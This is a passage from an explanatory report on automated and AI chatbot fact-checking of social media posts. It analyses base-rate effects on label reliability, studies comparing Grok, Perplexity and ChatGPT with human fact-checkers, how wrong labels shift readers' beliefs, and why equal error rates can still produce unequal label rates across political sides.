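A headline accuracy of 95% therefore means little by itself. A system that never labelled anything would be correct on 98% of these posts. To keep catching 190 false posts with only 5% of its labels wrong, the system could mislabel just 10 accurate posts, so it would have to judge 99.9% of accurate posts correctly.

Posts that somebody already doubts are much more likely to be false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to verify a post, using phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in the final sample and judged 51.4% of them true. If those verdicts are roughly right, nearly half of these posts were false. The table applies the same 95% system to 10,000 posts of three kinds; the 2% and 20% rates are assumptions.

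| Posts checked | False posts | False posts caught | Accurate posts labelled | Wrong share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every post, 2% false | 200 | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| Suspicious posts, 20% false | 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| Requested posts, 48.6% false | 4,860 | 4,617 | 257 | 5% |

The last row probably overstates the reliability of requested checks, because the system would be less accurate on doubted posts, which are likely to be harder to judge than holiday photographs. The 48.6% figure also relies on Grok's own verdicts and excludes the fifth of answered posts that received a mixed answer. But the effect of the base rate is large enough that it would remain even if these figures were considerably wrong. An operator that labels everything needs a far lower false-positive rate than one that answers questions, and it cannot infer that its labels are reliable from a test in which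 half the claims were false.

Checking only on request misses false posts that all their readers believe, because nobody asks for a check. A filter for suspicious posts could catch some of these.

### What counts as the right verdict

Calculating an error rate requires a correct label for each post, but many posts have no single correct label. For example, a post might say, "The council wasted £2 million on cycle lanes that nobody uses." The £2 million figure is easy to check. "Nobody uses" is an exaggeration, though a traffic count could show whether few people use the lanes. "Wasted" is an opinion about what the money should have bought. A system that labelled the post "false" because 300 people cycle there each day would be treating rhetoric as a factual error, while a "true" label would seem to endorse the complaint. A fair correction would give the cost and the traffic count without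 judging whether the money was wasted.

The rating scale also affects the number of errors. PolitiFact rates claims on six levels, from True to Pants on Fire. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the testers reduced the scale to true and false. On all six levels, its accuracy ranged from 10% for claims that PolitiFact had rated True to 47% for those it had rated Mostly True.

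Recent models also disagree most in the middle of the scale. Lenz, a fact-checking company, gave 1,000 claims from its users to five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5. According to its report, *Beyond Benchmarks*, the models were unanimous on only 37% of the 997 claims with usable answers. On another 40% they were one step apart on a five-point scale, for example True against Mostly True. All five agreed on 54% of the claims that most models rated True, but on only 5% of those that most rated Mostly True. On 34 claims, one model answered True and another False. Lenz had no reference verdicts, so the figures measure disagreement and not error. Still, at least one model must have been badly wrong on each of those 34 claims, if the claim had an answer at all.

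Two checkers can also disagree because they assess different aspects of a post. Wack and Warren found posts that Grok had judged true but that carried a visible Community Note calling them misleading. In 37.4% of these cases, the note dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail, and did not dispute the central claim. Grok and the note's writer could both have been right in these cases, so counting every such mismatch as an error could mark a correct judgement as wrong.

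Some verdicts are correct only for a time or a place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. "Prescriptions are free" is true in Wales but false for many adults in England, so a corrector needs to know where the claim's author lives, or at least say which country its verdict covers.

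### How often chatbots agree with fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these systems in everyday use. They collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's chatbot with an account on the platform. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

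When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases they disagreed strongly, with one rating the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third they disagreed more mildly. A user who asked only one bot would not have known when the other disagreed.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's public account agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API, the interface that developers use, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their rate was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Differences in prompts, search or computing time could explain the gap between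 the public and API versions. Because versions can differ in this way, an operator should test the one its users see.

A hundred posts is a small sample for judging systems that have answered more than a million requests. If each post were an independent trial, the margin of error around 54.5% would be about ten percentage points either way. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision of the paper, which reports 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts rated by three hired professionals. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap is much narrower than before, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often.

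A system that agrees with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other can still make many mistakes. Suppose two fact-checkers each answer a true-or-false question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. A system that was always right would agree with either of them 80% of the time. One that agreed with them 68% of the time would be about as reliable as a single fact-checker, getting one question in five wrong.

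Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading LLM fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But reactions split along party lines when participants knew that a check came from Grok, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. A correct verdict can therefore help one group of readers less than another because of whose system delivered it.

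### Old claims and new ones

Better evidence can raise accuracy a lot, at least for claims that somebody has already checked. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025, on PolitiFact's six-level scale. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines how often a model was right when it used a label with the share of claims with that label that it identified, then averages the results across labels. A perfect score is 1. Without outside evidence, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but Google's models did worse with search and rarely cited anything.

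The researchers then gave each model between three and nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, which their software had picked from a database of more than 24,000. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is access to the right information rather than reasoning. The experiment is a lenient test of that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the software placed the matching article among the top three for 96% of claims, so a model could score well by copying the answer. The result is good evidence that software can recognise a returning rumour such as the Sonoma photograph, but much weaker evidence about claims that no fact-checker has seen. DeVerna and colleagues say that their models might do worse on breaking news.

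In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how chatbots respond to claims before and after it publishes an article about them. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publication, and again once the article was online. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and it gave incorrect details that a reader would find reassuring, including a street, a date and an Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first.

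Publication often helped the models answer correctly. Every model that had been wrong about the cabin window was right afterwards, but two Gemini models still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact gives the number of errors but not the number of answers it checked, so its article provides no error rate. OpenAI objected that most ChatGPT users don't use the API and that the prompts linked to posts instead of including the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Renault and colleagues found the API version of Grok more reliable than the public bot, so either kind of access can be the more reliable one.

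Other tests from 2026 give a better impression of current systems, and their figures vary with the task:

- In July, NPR and the company NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).
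- Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots. The best answered over 90% correctly when they could choose from a list, but accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write the answer themselves, as a corrector does.
- Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer with one wrong date would count the same as a wrong verdict.

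NPR's questions all concerned false stories, and Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false or misleading. Such tests show when a system misses a false claim, but they can hardly detect one that is too quick to call things false. A comparison by Wack and Warren covers both kinds of error. They used one of Perplexity's search models to check a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Where the model produced a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Perplexity's model makes mistakes too, but if it was right in even half of the disagreements, about one in ten of Grok's "false" verdicts in the sample were about accurate posts.

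### What a wrong verdict does to a reader

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers ignore errors in automated fact-checks. They showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within both groups, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, human fact-checks or fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or to choose whether to reveal ChatGPT's fact-check by clicking a button.

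ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and remaining unsure about 13. Only 18% of its "false" labels were wrong, because half the headlines were false. On the 10,000 posts in the earlier example, the same error rates would produce 180 correct "false" labels and 1,960 wrong ones.

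The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's checks produced no significant change; the estimate was a fall of 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.0 to 0.9. The average conceals errors that moved people the wrong way:

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Change in belief | 95% confidence interval |
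|---|---|---|
| True, wrongly called false | −12.8 points | −18.7 to −6.9 |
| False, called unsure | +9.1 points | 1.7 to 16.4 |

The uncertain replies often said that an event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it. A reader inclined to dismiss the headline could take "It is possible" as mild support. The checks also made people 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, and 9.8 points more willing to share false ones that received an uncertain reply.

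Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks looked at slightly more than half of them. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have chosen to look at checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this does not show that the checks misled them.

The finding about wrong labels rests on four headlines, and the finding about uncertainty rests on two. DeVerna and colleagues ran both analyses after seeing that the checks had no overall effect. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model and had no web search for recent news. The comparison with human fact-checks mainly reflects the quality of the checks, not a distaste for machines. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which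 fact-checks kept their benefit when readers knew AI had been involved.

Newer systems are right more often, but readers still follow them when they are wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports this result from an experiment with left- and right-leaning chatbots. The better a system's general record, the more reason readers have to trust it, and the less likely they are to check when it makes a mistake.

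### Tainted truth and implied truth

Psychologists have named two ways labels can mislead readers. The tainted truth effect is the loss of trust in accurate content after a wrong warning. For example, in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had called them false. The implied truth effect can occur when a platform labels only some false posts, and readers take the absence of a label on the others as a sign that they are true.

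Wrong warnings reinforce readers' existing tendency to doubt true news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 experimental articles and found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. The tendency to doubt was stronger when headlines came with pictures, as posts often do. Even correct interventions can increase this doubt. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in falsehoods but also made accurate information seem less credible.

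Readers have more reason to trust unlabelled posts when the platform checks more posts. In the earlier example the system checked every post, and only 10 of the 9,320 unlabelled posts were false, or 0.1%, compared with 2% of all posts. If the system instead checks 1,000 of the 10,000 posts at random, it catches about 19 of the 200 false ones, and 1.8% of the unlabelled posts are false. A missing label is then almost no evidence of accuracy, but unlabelled posts look the same to readers in both cases. Platforms could keep readers from misinterpreting a missing label by marking which posts they have checked.

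Correction systems could also display confirmations, which would help people whose accurate posts are doubted. Community Notes contributors can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent these notes from appearing under the post. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample. Raters called them "helpful" in 60.6% of their ratings, against 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Across 39 organisations, 8% of verdicts were "true". Readers who see only these systems learn that a checked post is nearly always false.

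A wrong confirmation would give a falsehood an official endorsement. Operators would need to hold confirmations to at least the same standard of evidence as warnings, and word them narrowly enough that confirming a date does not appear to confirm the whole post.

### Speed, coverage and abstaining

In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok answered requests after a median of 59 seconds. Among the posts that eventually displayed a Community Note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 3.3% of all the queried posts displayed a note when the researchers collected their data.

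Fast answers get less review. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, so most readers could not easily check the reply. Fast answers are also least reliable when events are still unfolding. Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, describes a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab of about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict. When asked about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute, so two users who asked the same question could have come away with opposite beliefs.

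Quick replies may also draw effort away from slower checking. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports on a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after the chatbot's launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. If the chatbot caused the fall, part of its extra coverage replaced notes that people with opposing views would have had to approve.

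A system can make fewer errors by abstaining more often. Suppose the operator in the 10,000-post example sets a stricter threshold, so that the system catches only 120 of the 200 false posts but wrongly labels just 0.1% of the accurate ones, or about 10. The wrong share of its labels falls from 72% to 8%. About 480 fewer accurate posts are wrongly labelled, but 70 more false posts go unlabelled. That trade-off is easy to accept for celebrity gossip. For false reports that a polling station has closed, 70 more misses could keep people from voting, and a brief wrong label on an accurate post may do less harm. A single threshold for every subject would be simpler to explain, but it would not account for that difference.

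The system also needs a reliable way to tell when to abstain, and a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. In Lenz's test, the models gave confidence ratings of 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers, yet they disagreed on most claims. Requiring two systems to agree could work better. If both were right 95% of the time and made independent errors, together they would catch about 180 of the 200 false posts and wrongly label about 25 accurate ones, so 12% of the labels would be wrong. But errors are not independent in practice. Models from three companies got the fake cabin window wrong, and a second model would not have helped.

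How a system abstains also affects readers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes an AI note writer that researches each post and decides whether it needs a note. If it decides against one, readers see nothing, which avoids the vague "possible" that raised belief in false headlines but leaves room for the implied truth effect. A chatbot cannot so easily give no response, because a user has asked it a question. On the morning of the Sonoma rumour, a careful reply would have said that the only evidence was a set of photographs from one source, that the county had not yet responded, and that California was not due to mail its ballots for another ten days. This would have given readers a reason to doubt the rumour without a verdict that the evidence could not yet support.

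## Why one political side may be labelled more often

Critics of content moderation often infer bias from a count. In 2024 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president, attributed the higher rate of sanctions on conservatives' accounts to political bias, according to the magazine Reason. Applied to automated correction, the argument is:

1. The system labels one side's posts more often than the other's.
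2. A fair system would label both sides equally often.
3. Therefore the system is biased.

Which side is labelled more often can depend on whether one counts notes or accounts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed Community Notes and found that 60% were on posts by Republicans. The same notes concerned more Democratic accounts (20,889) than Republican ones (18,251), according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). That averages about 4.2 proposed notes per Democratic account and 7.2 per Republican account. These figures are not label rates, which would also require the number of posts each side published.

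The second premise is harder to defend. It would follow if corrections had to affect both sides equally, which an accurate corrector cannot guarantee, or if both sides posted false claims equally often. Whether they do is a factual question that needs evidence.

### How equal treatment produces unequal label rates

Suppose two groups post 1,000 claims each. Group A's include 100 false claims and Group B's include 300. The system checks every claim without using the author's identity. It correctly labels 80% of each group's false claims and wrongly labels 5% of each group's accurate ones.

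| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims labelled | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |
| False claims caught | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Accurate claims mislabelled | 45 of 900 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| Labels that are right | 80 of 125 (64%) | 240 of 275 (87%) |
| Unlabelled claims that are false | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 60 of 725 (8.3%) |

Group B receives more than twice as many labels as Group A, although an accurate claim from either group has the same 5% risk of being wrongly labelled. Group A receives more wrong labels in total because it posts more accurate claims. Group B's readers see three times as many unlabelled falsehoods as Group A's readers.

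A critic could ask the system for equal error rates, equal label rates or equally reliable labels. This system provides only the first. Different numbers would not remove the conflict as long as the groups post different shares of false claims. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be those shares, $s$ the share of false claims the system catches and $f$ the share of accurate claims it mislabels. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the difference between their label rates is

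$$(p_B - p_A)(s - f).$$

When $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ, this is zero only if $s = f$. The system then labels accurate claims at the same rate as false ones, which makes it useless.

For reliability, it is easiest to count how many right labels a group receives for each wrong one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

Here $s/f$ is 16 for both groups, but Group A has one false claim for every nine accurate ones, and Group B has three for every seven. Group A therefore gets about 1.8 correct labels for each wrong one, and Group B gets about 6.9. If error rates are equal, a working system's labels can be equally reliable for both groups only if $f = 0$, meaning it never mislabels an accurate claim. Meeting all three demands would require both $f = 0$ and $s = f$, so the system would label nothing.

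Better technology would remove only part of the conflict. A system that made no errors would still label 10% of Group A's claims and 30% of Group B's.

An operator can equalise the label rates if it gives up equal error rates. Cutting Group B's labels to 125 would leave at least 175 of its false claims unlabelled. Raising Group A's labels to 275 would mislabel at least 175 accurate claims, because the group posted only 100 false ones. If 80 of Group B's 125 labels were correct, the labels would be equally reliable for both groups, but the system would catch only 27% of Group B's false claims, compared with 80% of Group A's.

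### Telling bias from behaviour

The same label rates can come from a biased system. Suppose both groups post 300 false claims, but the system checks all of Group B's claims and only a random 45% of Group A's. With the same error rates as before, it again labels about 12.5% of Group A's claims and 27.5% of Group B's. Someone who saw only the labels could not distinguish this system from the fair one.

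Four causes can produce such a gap, and more than one can operate at once.

| Cause | How it produces the gap | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal behaviour | One side posts more false claims | A random sample of each side's posts, which a politically mixed panel judges without seeing the authors |
| Biased claim selection | The system checks one side's posts more readily | Records of checked and unchecked posts, compared across sides for posts of similar accuracy and reach |
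| Biased verdicts | The system mislabels more of one side's accurate posts, or misses more of the other side's false ones | Swap tests, and blind rechecks of both labelled and unlabelled posts |
| One-sided requests | Users ask for checks mainly on one side's posts | Request logs, compared with a random sample of posts |

An AI note writer may add another filter if it proposes notes only where it predicts that raters will approve them.

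The random sample has to be large because false posts are rare. If 2% of one side's posts are false and 3% of the other's, even a comparison of 1,000 posts from each side could easily miss the difference.

An easier test is to check only whether labels on the more-labelled side are less reliable. If they are, the system may be labelling that side on weaker evidence. But this test can miss serious bias. If the system in the example mislabelled 10% of Group B's accurate claims instead of 5%, honest members of Group B would face twice the risk of being mislabelled that honest members of Group A did. Group B's labels would still be right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for Group A's, so the test would not detect the bias against Group B.

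### Do the two sides behave alike?

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues tested the behavioural explanation in a *Nature* paper, which Mosleh (2024) summarised in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They randomly chose 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half of the 9,000 had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

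The researchers also recorded the links that these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

The lay ratings are the most useful part of this design because the panel includes people from both political sides. Earlier research relied on fact-checkers, so critics could say that it measured the fact-checkers' politics, an objection that does not apply to this panel. However, the ratings apply to whole sites, and an unreliable site can publish an accurate story. The design also leaves out posts without links.

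The gap in low-quality links is about as large as the gap in suspensions, which is what a neutral policy might produce. This similarity does not prove that Twitter's policy was neutral, since the company could suspend accounts for reasons other than misinformation. David Rand, one of the paper's authors, claims only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, and says the same would be true if liberals had been suspended more. He also cautions that these users do not represent Americans in general and that the result comes from one period.

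Even where one group shares more misinformation on average, its members differ widely. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation*, scored more than 350,000 US Twitter users by the news sites they shared in posts about COVID-19 between January and July 2020. Users who shared more conservative sites tended to share less factual ones, but the correlation was only about −0.2, so political leaning accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in factual scores. Some of the most liberal users were also prone to sharing misinformation. A corrector that treated a user's politics as evidence against a claim would rely on a weak signal and would penalise many careful users for what others on their political side share.

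The size of the gap also varies by country. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that mainstream conservative politicians in Germany and the United Kingdom shared slightly lower-quality links than politicians on the left, but the gap was much smaller than in the United States. Mosleh and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in both countries. A ratio of right-wing to left-wing labels that is plausible for a corrector in the United States could therefore be a warning sign in Germany.

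### What Community Notes add

Renault and colleagues used judgements about individual posts instead of ratings of news sites. They collected English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts they followed. They counted a note as evidence that a post was misleading only if it reached helpful status, which requires approval from raters who usually disagree.

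Of the 19,569 helpful notes, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 were on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. When the researchers used only one of their two methods for inferring party from connections, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. The share of helpful notes that were on posts by Republicans was highest for health, at 82%, and lowest for the economy, at 64%.

The 2.3 ratio combines two differences. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats' posts, and raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts, compared with 6.8% for Democrats, also a ratio of about 1.5. Biased claim selection could explain the first difference, because contributors tend to flag their opponents and might include more Democrats than Republicans. If contributors had proposed the same number of notes on each side, the approval rates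 would still have produced a ratio of about 1.5.

The approval rates are also evidence against the idea that Democratic contributors were submitting large numbers of weak notes, which should have lowered the success rate on Republicans' posts. Renault and colleagues give this argument considerable weight, but as the example of Groups A and B shows, a higher success rate is compatible with some unfair flagging. The requirement for cross-party approval is stronger evidence, because a note that only Democrats liked should not have reached helpful status.

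The researchers also checked whether Republicans posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats wrote more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform. But that comparison counts posts, not views. Contributors are more likely to notice a false post that millions of people see, so a difference in reach could widen the gap in notes even if both sides were equally honest. In Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship*, one researcher who responded to the US Federal Trade Commission attributed the greater moderation of conservatives largely to their behaviour, but also argued that recommendation algorithms tend to reward right-leaning content. If that is true of X, part of the 2.3 ratio may come from reach.

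Helpful notes also don't cover every misleading post. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the scoring method leaves too much polarising content without a note. The 2.3 ratio could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which side's misleading posts are more polarising.

User requests seem to explain little of the gap on Community Notes. Since July 2024, X has let ordinary users request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,685 English-language posts that each received at least five requests. On a scale from −1 for Democratic to 1 for Republican, the users who wrote these posts averaged −0.035, so requesters did not single out either party. Notes also usually came before the fifth request. The median post took 13.4 hours to reach its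 fifth request, while contributors wrote notes after a median of 8.2 hours. The researchers estimate that requests prompted notes on only about 12% of the posts.

*Request a Note* also comes close to comparing similar posts from each side. Chuai and colleagues adjusted for topic, several features of the author, and an LLM's estimate of how misleading each post was. They found that the most Republican accounts still had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than the most Democratic ones. This gap is small, but the adjustment may hide some bias. One author feature was a score based on PolitiFact's ratings of the politicians the author followed, so any slant in those ratings would carry into the adjustment. The researchers also had political scores for fewer than half of the authors.

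Users' requests strongly influence which posts chatbots check. Renault and colleagues' study of Grok and Perplexity found that users of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Grok would therefore label more Republican posts false even if its verdicts were unbiased and both parties posted the same number of falsehoods.

### Making a false claim and being mentioned in one

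One study of professional fact-checkers can seem to show the opposite. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched for the names of 3,703 politicians in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. Compared with statements rated true, those rated false had 88% higher odds of mentioning mainly Democrats and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning mainly Republicans.

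The data don't show that fact-checkers called Democrats liars more often, because false statements that mention Democrats can be accusations against them. One accused John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, of rigging polls, so the "false" verdict was in his favour. Another false statement accused Bruce Rauner, a Republican governor, of wasting $1 billion, and that verdict was in his favour too. A label on a post can harm its author and help the person it accuses, so a study of bias has to record the party of each.

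The count reverses in PolitiFact's database, which names the speakers. Of the 13,693 checked statements by politicians, 8,053 came from Republicans and 5,640 from Democrats. These figures cover every statement PolitiFact chose to check, including true ones, so they show which party it checked more, not how often each party was wrong. Chuai and colleagues also cite a 2011 analysis by Ostermeier, which found that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones.

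To connect the two patterns, the researchers estimated which party each statement favoured. They treated a statement that mentioned Democrats and contained words of anger, contempt or disgust as favouring Republicans, and a similar statement about Republicans as favouring Democrats. By this measure, false statements leaned slightly Republican and true ones slightly Democratic. The method is crude, because counting words does not show whether the anger is directed at the politician named. Still, the result fits the explanation that many of the false claims about Democrats were attacks by their opponents.

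Chuai and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether fact-checkers scrutinize the right more closely or the right produces more falsehoods. Separating these explanations would probably require a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

### The dispute over how fact-checkers choose

According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*, PolitiFact's staff look for claims in news stories, advertisements, speeches and social media, take suggestions from readers, and ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact. These are reasonable ways to find claims worth a reader's time, but the resulting sample isn't random, which makes it a poor basis for comparing parties. Wack and Warren cite a finding that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles end in True or Mostly True. Politicians are presumably right more often than that, so the figure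 mainly reflects which claims PolitiFact decides to investigate.

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that the problems went beyond sampling. They objected that fact-checkers give one verdict to a statement containing several facts and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. In their view, these practices assume that facts are never open to genuine political debate. If a politician says that crime has risen, that immigration caused the rise and that a new law will reverse it, only the first part can be settled from published figures. A checker who gives a single verdict must decide which part matters most, and political sympathy could influence that decision.

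Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had made a selection error of their own by criticising the whole profession using examples from several organisations, some of which did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also argued that agreement among fact-checkers was evidence of their accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well.

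A later study, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for their different rating scales. Uscinski's objection applies to this result too.

When two fact-checking organisations agree on verdicts, this is weak evidence about how they select claims, since it covers only the claims that both chose. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) gathered 118,112 checked claims from 39 organisations and found that only 7,327, about 6%, overlapped with another organisation's work. They also describe an earlier comparison of 1,503 checks by PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker, of which 77 overlapped. Fact-checkers could be right about every claim they check and still give a distorted picture of which party misleads people more.

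Automation could make this problem worse or better. A check-worthiness classifier trained on fact-checkers' past choices would reproduce any slant in those choices and apply it to far more posts. But software can also cheaply check a random sample of posts, which few newsrooms could justify doing by hand. The operator could publish those results separately from the corrections it shows to readers, to give the public an estimate of each side's error rate that does not depend on anyone's judgment of what is newsworthy. A system can also address some of Uscinski and Butler's objections by splitting a compound statement into parts, checking the figures and declining to rate the prediction.

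### Are equal standards enough?

Some people hold that a corrector should apply the same standards to each side, but need not label them equally often. On this view, an accurate post should have the same risk of being wrongly labelled whoever wrote it, and a false post should have the same chance of being correctly labelled. Requiring equal label rates would make those chances depend on how often others in the author's party post falsehoods. It would also reward bad conduct, because a party could post twice as many false claims without receiving more labels.

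Equal standards have to apply to claim selection as well as verdicts. Suppose the operator in the example can check only 1,000 of the 2,000 claims. If it checked only Group B's claims, it would catch 240 false ones, compared with about 160 if it checked 500 from each group. Checking only Group B would be more efficient, but it would leave all of Group A's false claims unlabelled and put every wrong label on Group B. An operator that selected claims this way could truthfully report equal error rates at the verdict step while treating the two groups very differently.

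Others hold that a persistent imbalance undermines a corrector's legitimacy even when every label is deserved. A correction is useful only if readers believe it, and they see the labels but not the error rates. Chuai and colleagues warn that people who think fact-checkers are partial may distrust their findings whatever the evidence. A party that is labelled more often also has reason to ask who set the standards, especially if it had no part in choosing them.

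*Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,010 US social media users rated ten measures against misinformation. The results are some evidence that support for a measure depends partly on how fair people think it is. However, participants gave all their ratings in the same survey, and people may call a measure fair because they already support it.

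Concern about legitimacy is a good reason to investigate and explain an imbalance, but a weak reason to change accurate verdicts. Politicians can create a perception of unfairness by complaining, whether or not the complaint is justified. Facebook responded to such complaints by relaxing some of its standards. An operator can instead publish its selection criteria, have a politically mixed panel recheck a random sample of its verdicts, and report error rates for each side.

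Some critics would still object to the imbalance after such an audit, and making the system more cautious might not satisfy them. If the operator in the example raised its threshold for everyone, so that the system caught 60% of false claims and mislabelled only 0.5% of accurate ones, Group A would receive about 65 labels and Group B about 184. More than 90% of each group's labels would be right. But the ratio between the groups would rise from 2.2 to 2.8, because the eliminated wrong labels had been spread more evenly between the groups than the right ones.

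## Fairness in finding and ranking evidence

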